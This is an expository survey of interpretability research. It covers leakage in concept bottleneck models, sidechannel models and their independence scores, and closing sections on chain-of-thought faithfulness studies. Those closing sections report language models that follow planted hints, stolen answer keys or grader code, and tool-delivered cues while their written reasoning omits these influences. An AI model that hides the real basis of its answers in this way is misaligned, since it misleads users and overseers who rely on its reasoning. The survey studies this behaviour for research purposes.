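Rounding each score to yes or no before the label predictor gets it is an obvious but partial remedy. Researchers call a model that does this *hard*, and one that passes on the scores *soft*. Rounding turns both 0.71 and 0.79 into "yes", which destroys the code in the tail example, but a hundred yes-or-no values can together still carry a lot of information. Mahinpei and colleagues invented meaningless concepts, each of which split the digit images into two groups by an arbitrary rule about their pixels. Given one such concept, a label predictor could tell odd digits from even ones with 55.8% accuracy using the yes-or-no value and 59.2% using the score. With a hundred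 concepts, the accuracies were 78.3% and 92.4%.

Whether the 78.3% counts as leakage depends on the definition. The yes-or-no values were the true answers to the arbitrary rules, so they leaked nothing under Makonnen and colleagues' formula, but they gave the label predictor far more information than anyone would get from reading them. Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models*, likewise warn that hard models can leak through irrelevant concepts. Leakage in the strict sense can also survive rounding if the label predictor learns from predicted concepts instead of true ones. For example, if the concept predictor consistently makes the mistake of predicting a hooked beak for one species, the label predictor can use that mistake to identify the species.

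### When the list is too short

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade, which describes how aggressive the tumour looks. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't one of the model's concepts. If the image contains any hint of spread, training will tend to encode it in the scores for the concepts the model does have. The tumour grade the clinician reads then partly reflects whether the cancer has spread.

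Mahinpei and colleagues had built a small version of this problem. Each example came from three independent random numbers, and the label was whether at least two of them were positive. The model had concepts for only the first two. Half the time, these two numbers have the same sign, which determines the label. Otherwise the label depends on the third number, so predictions based only on the two true concepts can be right at most 75% of the time. Jointly trained models with λ at 0.1 or below were right more than 90% of the time because the missing concept had leaked into both of the others.

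Parisini and colleagues later removed concepts from five datasets and found more leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons. They also found more when λ was low or the label predictor was too simple for the task. Raising λ reduced leakage but never eliminated it. Makonnen and colleagues, working with artificial data, generally got higher estimates of leakage with 50 concepts than with 200. They suggest that a small set leaves out more information that the scores can then leak, though they add that leakage is harder to estimate in that case.

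A model can become inaccurate when its concepts are rounded to yes or no and the list of concepts is short. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez proposed two repairs in 2022. The first was to predict the yes-or-no concepts in a fixed order, using the earlier predictions to make each new one. This helps because real concepts are correlated. For example, a bird with a black crown usually has a black throat too (Park, 2026, *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*). The second was to add a bypass that gives the label predictor extra information not tied to any named concept.

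### Scores for leakage, and what they predict

Parisini and colleagues split leakage into two kinds and gave each a score. The *concepts-task leakage* score asks how much more a predicted concept reveals about the label than the true concept does. For concept i it is

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] ÷ H(y))

where I is again mutual information, this time with nothing known in advance. In the tail example, the true concept reveals nothing about the label and the score reveals everything, so CTL is 1, its highest value. The *interconcept leakage* score does the same for pairs of concepts:

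ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ) ÷ √(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ) ÷ √(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ)))

For example, it rises above zero if the scores for "tail" and "stripes" move together more closely than tails and stripes do in the actual animals. Averaging over all concepts or all pairs gives one figure of each kind for the whole model.

Parisini and colleagues tested the scores by comparing them with how far a model's label accuracy fell short of a benchmark after a person corrected every concept. The benchmark was a separate label predictor trained on the true concepts. Ordinary accuracy figures could not distinguish between two of the models, which both recognised every concept and label in a set of simple 3D scenes. After correction, one still matched the benchmark of 100%, while the other dropped to about 33%. The second model already had the concepts right, so correction only rounded its concept scores, and about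 two thirds of its labels depended on the detail that rounding removed.

Across eight datasets, the concepts-task score's correlation with this shortfall ranged from 0.49 to 0.84, and the interconcept score's ranged from 0.41 to 0.86. The range for an older leakage score was −0.06 to 0.82. The new scores are useful, but they did best on artificial images. The concepts-task correlation was 0.72 for birds and 0.49 for photographs of skin lesions, where a doctor might rely on a concept list. A correlation of 0.49 leaves about three quarters of the variation between models unexplained.

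If accuracy falls when a person supplies the true concepts, the model has certainly leaked, but a model that responds well to corrections may leak too. Parisini and colleagues show this with *concept embedding models*, which represent each concept by two lists of numbers, one for "present" and one for "absent". A correction selects one of the lists, and both can carry extra information about the label. In some of these models, the list that matched the truth revealed more about the label than the other list did, so the correction also helped the label predictor by passing on this extra information. They also cite an earlier result in which such models identified birds about as accurately with 90% of the concepts missing.

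Good performance under correction can also depend on the data. Park's hard model, which lets one correction update related concepts, reached 96.9% accuracy on birds after five corrections, compared with 76.8% for an ordinary hard model. But the usual version of the bird data gives each species its own profile of concepts, so the full list of 112 concepts determines the species, and few real tasks have such a list.

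### The dispute over benign leakage

In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) attribute the fault to the training objective, which rewards each score for containing its concept but doesn't stop it from containing other information. They added a penalty on anything in a score that its own true concept can't predict. Then they picked facts that were relevant to the label but missing from the concept list, such as an object's position. They measured what share of the uncertainty about those facts a model's internal values removed, beyond what the true concepts already revealed. The table compares a standard concept model with theirs at the strictest setting.

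| Images | Extra information, standard | Extra information, strict | Label accuracy, standard | Label accuracy, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (objects) | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D (simple scenes) | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Birds | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| Animals | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

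In the first two rows, the concepts give little information about the label, which is the shape of an object. The standard model still named the shape almost perfectly, so its answers depended very little on its concept list. Almudévar and colleagues say that their own model's lower accuracy is not a defect, since it shows that the model relies less on hidden information. The results on photographs support the method less strongly. On CIFAR-10, the penalty removed hardly any of the extra information and still lowered accuracy by three points. Almudévar and colleagues also found that correcting several concepts could increase a standard model's errors.

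*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) starts from the same loss of accuracy but draws the opposite conclusion. Concept lists are nearly always incomplete, so a model without leakage will often be too inaccurate to use. Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage *benign* if it meets two conditions. *Sufficiency* means that the extra part of the model's representation holds all the information about the label that is in the image but not in the concepts. *Localisation* means that what a concept contributes to the label is in the part of the representation that changes when someone corrects that concept. To encourage both, training also penalises label errors that remain after every concept is set to its true value.

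In the main test, which used the bird images with only 22 concepts, a leaky model with 500 unnamed numbers beside the concepts named 73.3% of birds correctly. An independently trained model without those numbers named 47.6% correctly. The leaky model recognised the concepts about as well as the other model and gained more from corrections. The two also weighted the concepts similarly, sharing an average of 4.3 of the five heaviest inputs for each species. Two non-leaky models trained from different random starts shared 4.5. Espinosa Zarlenga therefore asks in what sense the leaky model is harder to interpret.

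The weights don't settle that, because 500 small inputs can together outweigh five large ones. Espinosa Zarlenga also argues that with an incomplete list even a non-leaky model can't fully explain its predictions. This seems to conflate explaining why a bird belongs to its species with explaining why the model gave its answer. Twenty-two concepts can't do the first, but they do the second if the model decides from rounded concepts alone, even when its answer is wrong. The leaky model is right more often, but the list doesn't include the reasons for many of its right answers.

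In October 2026, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, proved in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* that a model can satisfy localisation exactly, come arbitrarily close to sufficiency, and still make arbitrarily worse predictions when its concepts are corrected. Suppose a model often misses tails in dark photographs, and its unnamed numbers encode the darkness. The label predictor may learn that "no tail" in a dark photograph usually means an animal with a tail. When a person corrects the tail score, the unnamed numbers don't change, so the label predictor receives a combination that was rare or absent in training.

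Their experiments concern people who correct only some of the concepts, as is likely with a list of fifty. They trained bird models on 80 different sets of 50 concepts and corrected the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. With Espinosa Zarlenga's training method, the models did slightly better on average once every concept was right. But in 91.2% of the orders, the model was at some point worse than with no corrections. A further penalty on any single correction that increases the error reduced this to 51.4% and left accuracy almost unchanged. These percentages count any increase in average error, and the increases were small. With the further penalty, the harm at the worst point averaged about a thirteenth of what it was before. Harm was more common when the concepts explained less of the label.

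The three papers largely agree on the facts. They all accept that concept scores carry extra information, that a short concept list makes this worse, and that the extra information can make a correct intervention harmful. The proof shows that the two conditions are not a guarantee, but Espinosa Zarlenga had already written that no property of the concept representations alone could ensure that corrections work, because that also depends on the label predictor. The remaining disagreement is about what a concept list is for. A radiologist who wants an accurate second opinion, and a way to tell the model about a bone spur it has missed, may reasonably prefer the leaky model, provided that its makers have tested it with partial corrections. An auditor who wants to know whether anything besides the listed concepts affected a decision needs a list that leaves nothing out. For the auditor, even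 benign leakage is a failure, because sufficiency requires the model to use the information that the list omits.

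## Concept classifiers with a second, unreadable route

A short concept list limits how accurate a model can be. In *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025) sorted small photographs of ten kinds of clothing using eight concepts, such as "tops" and "shoes". Four kinds, such as trousers and bags, each have their own concept, but T-shirts, pullovers and shirts share "tops", and sandals, sneakers and ankle boots share "shoes". Even a model that got every concept right would have to guess within each group, so it would be right 4/10 + (6/10 × 1/3) = 60% of the time. An ordinary network was right 92.7% of the time.

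Leakage can close this gap by hiding the missing information in the concept scores. Designers can also close it openly by adding a second route, called a *sidechannel* or *residual*. The network computes extra numbers from the photograph and passes them to the label predictor along with the concepts, but nobody specifies what the numbers stand for. With a sidechannel, Kalampalikis and colleagues' model reached 92.4%.

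Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, got a similar gain on photographs of 50 kinds of animal. They cut a list of 85 concepts to nine. Models using only those nine were right about 68% of the time, and adding 20 unnamed numbers raised this to about 92%. The reader still gets the concept list, but the answer may now come from the unnamed numbers. Unlike leakage, a bypass is in a known place, so an engineer can switch it off and see which answers change.

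### Switching the bypass off

Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, show that a wide range of these models fit one formula:

p(y|x) = Σ p(c|x) × p(z|x) × p(y|c,z), summed over all values of c and z

Here x is the photograph, c the concept values, z whatever the bypass carries, and y the label. For each combination of c and z, the formula multiplies the chance that this photograph produces those concept values, the chance that it produces that bypass value, and the chance of the label given both, and then adds up these products. In a *concept residual model*, one network computes the concepts, another computes z as a list of numbers, and a third takes both and outputs the label. Each photograph gives one c and one z, so the sum has only one term.

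To switch the bypass off, Debot and Marra replace p(z|x) with p(z), which is the same for every photograph. The photograph can then affect the label only through the concepts. Their *Sidechannel Independence Score*, or SIS, is the share of inputs that get the same answer either way:

SIS = share of inputs x for which (normal answer) = (answer with the bypass off)

Suppose a model has one concept, "hooked beak", and one bypass number z. It answers "hawk" if 2 × (hooked beak) + z is above 1. In the five photographs below, z averages 0, so switching the bypass off means setting z to 0.

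| Photo | Hooked beak | z | Normal answer | Answer with z = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | hawk (3.5) | hawk (2) |
| 2 | 1 | −1.5 | other (0.5) | hawk (2) |
| 3 | 0 | 1.5 | hawk (1.5) | other (0) |
| 4 | 0 | −1.0 | other (−1.0) | other (0) |
| 5 | 0 | −0.5 | other (−0.5) | other (0) |

The answers match for three of the five photographs, so the SIS is 60%. The comparison also helps with single decisions. Someone who reads "hooked beak" next to the answer "other" for photo 2 can find out that the concept alone would have given "hawk". Espinosa Zarlenga defends models with a bypass by arguing that a partial explanation is still useful, but it is more useful if the reader knows which decisions it fails to cover.

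Debot and Marra give the example of a score of 60% on 1,000 test items, with a 95% confidence interval of 58% to 62%. That interval is too narrow. They use Hoeffding's inequality, by which the chance that a score measured on n items is off by ε or more is at most 2e^(−2nε²). Setting this to 0.05 with n = 1,000 gives

ε = √(ln 40 ÷ 2,000) ≈ 0.043

so the interval should run from about 55.7% to 64.3%. An interval of plus or minus two points would take about 4,600 test items.

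The score also depends on the constant that replaces z. For models trained in the ordinary way, Debot and Marra used the average z over the training data. The label predictor may never have received that value in training, so some answers may change because the input is unfamiliar, not because the model relies on the bypass. Replacing a chain of thought with random digits could change answers for the same reason.

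### A readable rule with unreadable ingredients

A model may need its bypass even when the concepts contain all the relevant information. For example, a staircase lamp may have a switch at each end of the stairs and be on when exactly one switch is up. Logicians call this relation *exclusive or* (XOR). A model receives a photograph of both switches, scores the concepts c₁ ("first switch up") and c₂ ("second switch up"), and must predict whether the lamp is on.

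Many designers prefer a *linear* label predictor, which multiplies each concept by a weight and adds the results, because its weights are easy to read. But no linear predictor can predict the lamp correctly in all four cases. Suppose it answers "on" when w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + b is above zero. The two cases with one switch up require w₁ + b > 0 and w₂ + b > 0, which add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. The cases with no switch up and both switches up require b ≤ 0 and w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0, which add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0, contradicting the first sum.

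A bypass removes the problem. The network can compute z₁, which is 1 when only the first switch is up, and z₂, which is 1 when only the second is. The predictor then outputs "on" when z₁ + z₂ is above 0.5, which is always correct. This rule is simple, but its inputs are two unnamed numbers, and it gives both concepts a weight of zero.

Debot and Marra call a model *functionally interpretable* if people can read the rule that produces its answer, and *representation interpretable* if people can read all the inputs to that rule. The lamp model with a bypass has a readable rule but unreadable inputs. A neural network that gets only the two switches has readable inputs, but people can't read how it combines them. A short logical rule, "one switch is up and the other is not", is readable in both senses, so the conflict here comes from requiring a linear rule.

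Logical rules can also hide a bypass. In one design that Debot and Marra examine, the bypass selects which of the model's readable rules to apply. Suppose a lender's model has the rules "refuse if income is low" and "refuse if income is low and debts are high". An applicant with a low income and few debts is refused under the first rule and approved under the second. The lender's letter can state the rule that the model used, and the applicant can check that it leads to the decision, but the choice of rule may have depended on the applicant's postcode.

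An older measure, the *completeness score* from Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez's *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, would not detect the bypass in the lamp model. It divides the information that the concepts give about the label by the information that the concepts and the input give together. The switches determine whether the lamp is on, so the score is 1, its maximum. But if all four switch positions are equally common, z₁ and z₂ average 0.25 each. Fixing them at 0.25 makes the model answer "off" every time, so the SIS is only 50%.

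Havasi and colleagues wanted to know whether a concept list lacks information, and their score measures this. The SIS is better for tracing an answer back to the list. The lamp model reads the switches twice, once for the list and once for the bypass. If the network misreads a switch while scoring the concepts, the mistake appears in the list, but a misreading in the bypass changes the answer without appearing there.

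### What it costs to use the bypass less

Debot and Marra ran experiments on two image datasets. CelebA has 200,000 photographs of celebrities, and the models had to predict whether a person is male, young or attractive from concepts such as blond hair, which don't provide enough information for the task. In MNIST-Addition, the models had to add two handwritten digits, and the concepts are sufficient because they identify both digits.

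Models trained only for accuracy scored low on both. On MNIST-Addition, even models whose label predictor was a neural network did so, though the network could have learned to add from the concepts alone. Ordinary training rewards a correct answer equally whichever route produces it, so a model may use its bypass heavily without needing it.

Debot and Marra therefore added a training penalty based on how far the model's probabilities for each image move when the bypass is off. If a model gives "young" a 90% chance normally and 60% with the bypass off, the gap is 0.3, and training adds a multiple of that gap to the error. The penalty is stricter than the SIS, which counts this case as agreement because both figures are above 50%.

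With the penalty, the models with neural label predictors added digits accurately without relying on the bypass. Models with a linear predictor could not be both accurate and independent of the bypass, as the lamp example suggests. A model with logical rules also did badly at first, but with rules taken from a decision tree it became nearly perfect in both accuracy and independence.

On CelebA the concepts are insufficient, so independence reduces accuracy somewhat. The most accurate linear model had an accuracy of 84.75% with the penalty and 84.94% without it. Many of the largest weights for "young" belonged to unnamed numbers in the model without the penalty, and to concepts such as grey hair in the model with it. But Debot and Marra picked the penalised model for its accuracy from versions with many penalty strengths, so the 0.19-point difference is the accuracy lost by relying on the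 bypass less, not by giving it up.

Kalampalikis and colleagues had tried a simpler method, *dropout*, which switches off the whole bypass at random during training so the model must learn to predict without it. Debot and Marra tested a version of this on CelebA, where it raised the SIS less than their penalty did. Kalampalikis and colleagues measure reliance differently, by the share of a model's predictive power that comes through the concepts, and they aim for more than half.

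A model can meet that standard and still need its bypass for many of its answers. If the clothing concepts carry only the information in their names, they can't give more than 60% accuracy on their own, while the full model is right 92.4% of the time. Switching off the bypass must then change the answer for at least 32.4% of the photographs, so the SIS can't be above 67.6%. For a pullover, the concepts may narrow ten kinds of clothing to three, but the bypass still chooses among those.

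### When agreement misleads

A high SIS can mean little if one answer is much more common than the others. Suppose a lender's model approves 90% of applicants, decides entirely through its bypass, and approves everyone when the bypass is off. Its SIS is 90%, although the concepts never affect a decision. Looking only at the refusals exposes the problem, because every refusal becomes an approval when the bypass is off.

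MNIST-Addition is an extreme case of this. It has 19 possible sums, from 0 to 18, and a model that answers "no" to each of them is right on 18 of the 19. Debot and Marra therefore used "subset" versions of accuracy and the SIS, where "subset" normally means that all the outputs for an example must match. For CelebA they used the ordinary versions, so readers should compare those scores with how often each answer occurs.

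Agreement also doesn't show that the concepts were needed. In photo 1 of the hawk example, the model answers "hawk" with the bypass off, so the photo counts towards independence. But z is 1.5, which is enough for "hawk" on its own. If a person corrected "hooked beak" to "no", the answer would stay the same. The SIS tests whether the bypass can be removed, so finding out whether the concepts matter requires a separate test that changes them.

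The SIS also can't detect leakage inside the concepts. A tail score of 0.71 or 0.79 that also encodes the species still does so when z is fixed, and the SIS could be 100%. Adding a bypass doesn't prevent this leakage. In artificial data with a missing third concept, Mahinpei and colleagues gave a jointly trained model a spare unit that could have learned that concept. The unit did not reliably learn it, and the named scores still carried extra information.

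Debot and Marra guard against leakage by rounding each concept to yes or no and by not letting label errors adjust the concept predictor. Without these safeguards, their penalty could increase leakage, because a model could satisfy the penalty by moving hidden information from the bypass into the concept scores. Some risk remains because their label predictors learn from predicted concepts instead of true ones.

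### Good corrections, heavy reliance

People who build concept models often test them by correcting the concepts and checking whether accuracy improves. Havasi and colleagues did this to address the worry that a bypass would make corrections useless. They gave models a bypass and trained them on only part of the concept list. Corrections worked about as well as in models trained on the full list, though they helped more slowly at first on bird photographs.

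But this test doesn't show what the model uses when nobody corrects it. Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models*, added two tests. One replaced a photograph's concepts with those of a random other photograph. The other kept the concepts and put arbitrary values in the bypass. The researchers also tried three ways to *disentangle* the two routes, so that the bypass would not repeat information in the concepts. The first penalised correlation between the routes, the second (*whitening*) transformed all the values to remove correlations, and the third penalised mutual information, which also covers dependence that correlation misses. The table gives the models' accuracy on the 200 bird species.

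| Model | Normal | True concepts | Random concepts | Random bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bypass | 75% | 99% | 2% | – |
| Plain bypass | 79% | 93% | 75% | 4% |
| Correlation penalty | 79% | 94% | 61% | 16% |
| Whitening | 79% | 96% | 60% | 22% |
| Mutual information penalty | 76% | 96% | 19% | 44% |

When the plain model was given another bird's concepts, it was still right 75% of the time, so it was getting most of its answers from the bypass. Correcting its concepts raised its accuracy from 79% to 93%, and that increase alone would make it look as if the model decides from its concepts.

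A numerical example shows how accuracy can rise when concepts are corrected but barely fall when they are replaced with false ones. Suppose the bypass usually scores the right species 3 points above its nearest rival, but in some photographs scores it 1 point below. The concepts can raise or lower this margin by up to 2 points. True concepts can then put the right species ahead in the photographs where it was behind (−1 + 2 = 1), while false concepts still leave it ahead in the others (3 − 2 = 1).

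The random bypass test has its own bias, because arbitrary values may point to a wrong species, whereas the constant in the SIS is meant to carry no information about the photograph. The plain model's 4% may therefore overstate its reliance on the bypass, but the 75% with random concepts doesn't have this problem.

The mutual information penalty had the largest effect. With random concepts, accuracy fell to 19%, so the model was using its concepts far more. The penalty also lowered normal accuracy by three points. The model still relied on the bypass, since putting arbitrary values in it cut accuracy to 44%.

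Disentangling can't remove that reliance when the concept list is short. Zabounidis and colleagues also used photographs of 100 kinds of object in 20 groups of five, with the groups as concepts. Knowing the group leaves a one in five chance of guessing the object. The model with the mutual information penalty was right 60% of the time. With random concepts, its accuracy fell to 8%, compared with 59% for the plain model, so it was clearly using the groups. But the information that distinguished the five objects in a group came through the bypass, and keeping the two routes separate doesn't make that information readable.

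Debot and Marra argue that disentangling isn't necessary either, since a label predictor can ignore a bypass whatever it contains. Disentangling can also do harm. In the lamp example, z₁ and z₂ contain only information about the switches, so removing all information already in the concepts would leave the linear model unable to solve the task.

Marcou and colleagues do the opposite and link the two routes on purpose. Their model learns how the concepts and the unnamed numbers vary together and uses this to update the numbers after a correction, so that they still fit the concepts. With one concept and one unnamed number, the rule is

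change in unnamed number = (covariance ÷ variance of the concept) × change in concept

where all values are on the model's internal scale. If the covariance is 0.6, the variance is 1 and a correction raises the concept by 3, the unnamed number rises by 1.8.

They also trained the model to predict well after every concept had been corrected, which mattered more as the bypass grew. With 500 unnamed numbers, correcting the concepts hardly changed accuracy without this training, but with it the model responded to corrections about as well as it did with 20 unnamed numbers.

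Marcou and colleagues tested how well the model responds to corrections, but one of their results also bears on how much it relies on the bypass. On bird photographs with 22 concepts, accuracy rose above 90% once every concept was correct, while a linear classifier given only the 22 true concepts reached 84.9%. The model's label predictor is linear too, so some of its right answers depended on the bypass even after a person had checked the whole list. Part of the effect of each correction also passed through the unnamed numbers, where the reader can't follow it.

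## Written reasoning that leaves out a hint

Researchers put a known influence into a language model's prompt and check whether the model's written reasoning includes it. They do this because a language model has no separate bypass that an engineer could find and switch off, as a concept model has.

Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say A. Then they ask again with a hint that points to another option, such as "a Stanford professor indicates the answer is C". In cases where the answer changes to C, they read the chain of thought to see whether the model acknowledges the hint's influence. If the chain of thought supports C without mentioning the professor, it leaves out something that apparently changed the model's answer.

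The method goes back to a 2023 experiment by Turpin and colleagues. As Barez and colleagues describe it, Turpin's team arranged the options in a prompt so that the correct one was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, early models from OpenAI and Anthropic, then often chose that position even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of tasks. The models produced detailed reasoning for their wrong answers but never mentioned the position. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers likewise never mentioned the position of the stockings.

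In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether *reasoning models*, which developers train to reason at length before answering, mention the hints they use. There were six kinds of hint: someone's opinion, an answer the model had supposedly given earlier, a black square beside the hinted option, a line of metadata containing an answer, code from the grader, and a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer. They found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hints it used 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time. For the unauthorised-access hints, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for DeepSeek-R1.

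Reasoning that left out the hint was on average much longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omission. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched a hint. The models learned to choose those answers more than 99% of the time, but in most of the test settings they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. Anthropic cautions that the questions were easy enough for the models to answer without a chain of thought, and that a model might find it harder to leave out its real reasons on a more difficult task.

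### Switches that happen by chance

A model may change its answer the second time even without a hint. If it happens to land on C, it has no hint to credit, so counting its silence as an omission would be unfair. Chen and colleagues correct for this by assuming that chance switches spread evenly over the options. Let n be the number of options, p the share of answers that move to the hinted option, and q the share that move to any other new option. There are n − 2 of these other options, so about q ÷ (n − 2) of the answers would have reached the hinted option by chance. This gives

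share of switches due to the hint = 1 − q ÷ ((n − 2) × p)

Suppose a question has four options, and after a hint is added, 25% of answers move to the hinted option and 10% move to the other two combined. Then about 5% would have moved to the hinted option anyway, so the hint accounts for 20 of the 25 percentage points, or 80% of those switches. If the model mentions the hint in 20% of all switches to the hinted option, the corrected rate is 20% ÷ 0.8 = 25%.

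The assumption fails for hints that point to the right answer. Such a hint can only change the answer to a question the model first got wrong, and models often get these questions right on a second attempt without the hint. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so for about 15% of them and Claude Opus 4.1 for about 31%. Chance switches therefore land disproportionately on the hinted option, and the correction removes too few of them.

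*CRoS* (2026), which presents a training method for more faithful reasoning, avoids most of this problem. Its test uses only wrong hints, on questions that the model answers correctly without them. The questions are also open-ended, so the model is unlikely to reach the hinted answer by guessing.

### Newer models and different judges

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran the test on 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases, excluding a sixth hint type that added no text. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the reasoning relied on the hint in 69.7% of these cases. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, with no clear relation to model size.

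DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, nearly twice what Chen and colleagues had found. Young suggests three reasons: the new hints were more explicit, the model may have changed since the earlier study, and the judge applied a broader standard.

Changing only the judge can change the result substantially. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, scored the same 10,276 cases in other ways. A search for phrases such as "the professor suggested" gave 74.4%. Adding a panel of three language models to decide the cases where the search found nothing gave 82.6%. The table compares this combined method with the Sonnet judge.

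| Hint | Sonnet judge | Word search plus panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Metadata with an answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grader's expected answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| A stolen answer key | 79.4% | 88.4% |

When the hint was a professor's opinion, the word search and panel counted 883 cases as acknowledged that the Sonnet judge rejected, and the reverse happened twice. A model may write that the professor favours C and then argue for C on other grounds. The word search counts this as an acknowledgement, while the Sonnet judge requires the reasoning to depend on the professor. The choice of method also changes how the models rank, and Qwen3.5-27B came first by one method and seventh by the other.

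Which standard is better depends on what the reader wants to know. A bare mention warns them that the prompt contained a hint, but it doesn't explain why the model chose C.

Which text people read also matters. Reasoning models usually write private reasoning before a visible answer. Using a keyword search, Young found hint-related words in about 87.5% of the private reasoning but only 28.6% of the visible answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. An answer can leave out a hint simply because it leaves out most of the reasoning, so Young's interpretation of the gap as suppression may be too strong. Whatever the cause, someone who reads only the answers will usually miss the hint.

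In 2026 researchers repeated Chen and colleagues' test on thirty models, including ten Claude models from Anthropic. Anthropic had written in 2025 that Claude Opus 4 used such hints much less than earlier models, and in some settings hardly at all. In the 2026 test, all thirty models, including every Claude model, still followed hints, though they followed wrong hints less often than right ones.

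All thirty models were more likely to credit a hint when it was wrong than when it was right, by a median of 34 percentage points. Part of this gap comes from the method. When a hint is right, good reasoning leads to the same answer, so a judge can't easily tell whether the model relied on the hint. Counting whether a model merely mentioned the hint, instead of whether it credited the hint, reduced the gap to about 21 points. Some models had also probably solved the question on the second attempt without relying on the hint. Leaving out every question that a model got right at least once in five tries without a hint reduced the gap to 19 points.

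The remaining gap fits an earlier result in *Unspoken Hints* (2025), where plain hints to the right answer made models more accurate, but the rate at which models acknowledged them was often below 10%. Young's rates come only from hints to wrong answers, so they probably overstate how often models disclose hints that lead them to the right answer.

The replication could not reproduce Chen and colleagues' 2025 figures for DeepSeek-R1. The model followed wrong hints far less often than in the original study, and the researchers could not explain why. With Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge, the measured rate at which R1 credited hints was also much higher. On the same transcripts, Claude 3 Opus, a judge from nearer the time of the original study, gave a rate close to the published one.

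One transcript shows how judges can disagree. The question was what doctors should do for a competent 87-year-old woman who refuses insulin, and the hint was grader code that accepted only B, seeking a legal guardian. In its private reasoning, R1 returned to the code several times and once proposed going along with it, but ended on C, respecting her refusal. Its visible answer then chose B on the grounds that the woman had no family, and didn't mention the code. Claude Opus 4.8 decided that R1 had credited the hint, because R1's reasoning favoured C and the code explained the switch to B. Claude 3 Opus decided that R1 had not credited it, because R1 had argued against using the code.

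The researchers could read only summaries of the reasoning from the newest Claude models and all the GPT and Gemini models. GPT-5.6 models rarely mentioned the hints they followed, but their full reasoning may have included hints that the summaries left out.

### Cues that arrive through tools

In these tests the hint comes with the question. A model working as an agent also reads emails, files and web pages through software tools, and these can influence its answers too. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open-weight models questions on which people's values differ, such as a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. Each prompt also contained text indicating what the user preferred, either a summary of the user's views or raw material, such as emails or browser history, from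 which the model had to infer them. The same text appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call.

In the test, called FACE-Eval, the model has to state in its reasoning that it is fitting its answer to the preference, not just mention the preference. All 15 models did this 8 to 77 percentage points less often when the cue came through a tool. They also did it less often when they had to infer the preference.

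A model that rarely states this decision may also rarely follow the cue, so Gema and colleagues calculate how often a model follows it silently:

silent following = share of answers that follow the preference × (1 − share of those where the reasoning states the decision)

If half of the answers follow the preference and the reasoning states the decision in 60% of those, the silent rate is 0.5 × 0.4 = 20%. For all 15 models, this rate was 3 to 21 points higher with tool cues. OLMo 3.1-32B had a 77-point gap in stating its decision, but it seldom followed tool cues, so its silent rate stayed low.

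"Following" here doesn't always mean that the cue changed the answer. Pooled over the models, answers matched the preference between 43% and 58% of the time, depending on the condition. Each scenario appears with both preferences, so a model that always took the same side would match half the time even if the cue had no influence. Gema and colleagues reduce this problem by keeping only cases where the model took no firm position without the cue. Some of the remaining matches are probably coincidences, and in those cases the model's reasoning isn't incomplete just because it doesn't credit the cue.

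Telling models to attribute all relevant information to its source did not reliably help. It narrowed the gap between tool cues and user messages for seven models and widened it for four. For four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because they silently followed cues in the user's message more often. Gema and colleagues also had another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, look for answers fitted to a preference. Access to the reasoning helped it slightly when the cue was in the user's message, but made no detectable difference when the cue came through a tool.

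### Omission and falsehood

Barez and colleagues use results like Chen and colleagues' to argue that a chain of thought alone does not explain an answer. To estimate how much research assumes that it does, they had GPT-4o classify 1,000 recent papers whose abstracts mention chain of thought or a close equivalent. In 21.7% of them, a method or safety argument depended on the reasoning being a true account of the model's computation. This was true of 14 of 35 papers in medicine and 14 of 37 on autonomous systems. These papers would have a problem if the reasoning were unfaithful, but the survey does not show whether it was in any of them.

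Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the hint test doesn't distinguish leaving something out from saying something false. A neural network computes many things in parallel, and a short text has to omit most of them. The text could describe some of the model's real reasons correctly without mentioning the professor.

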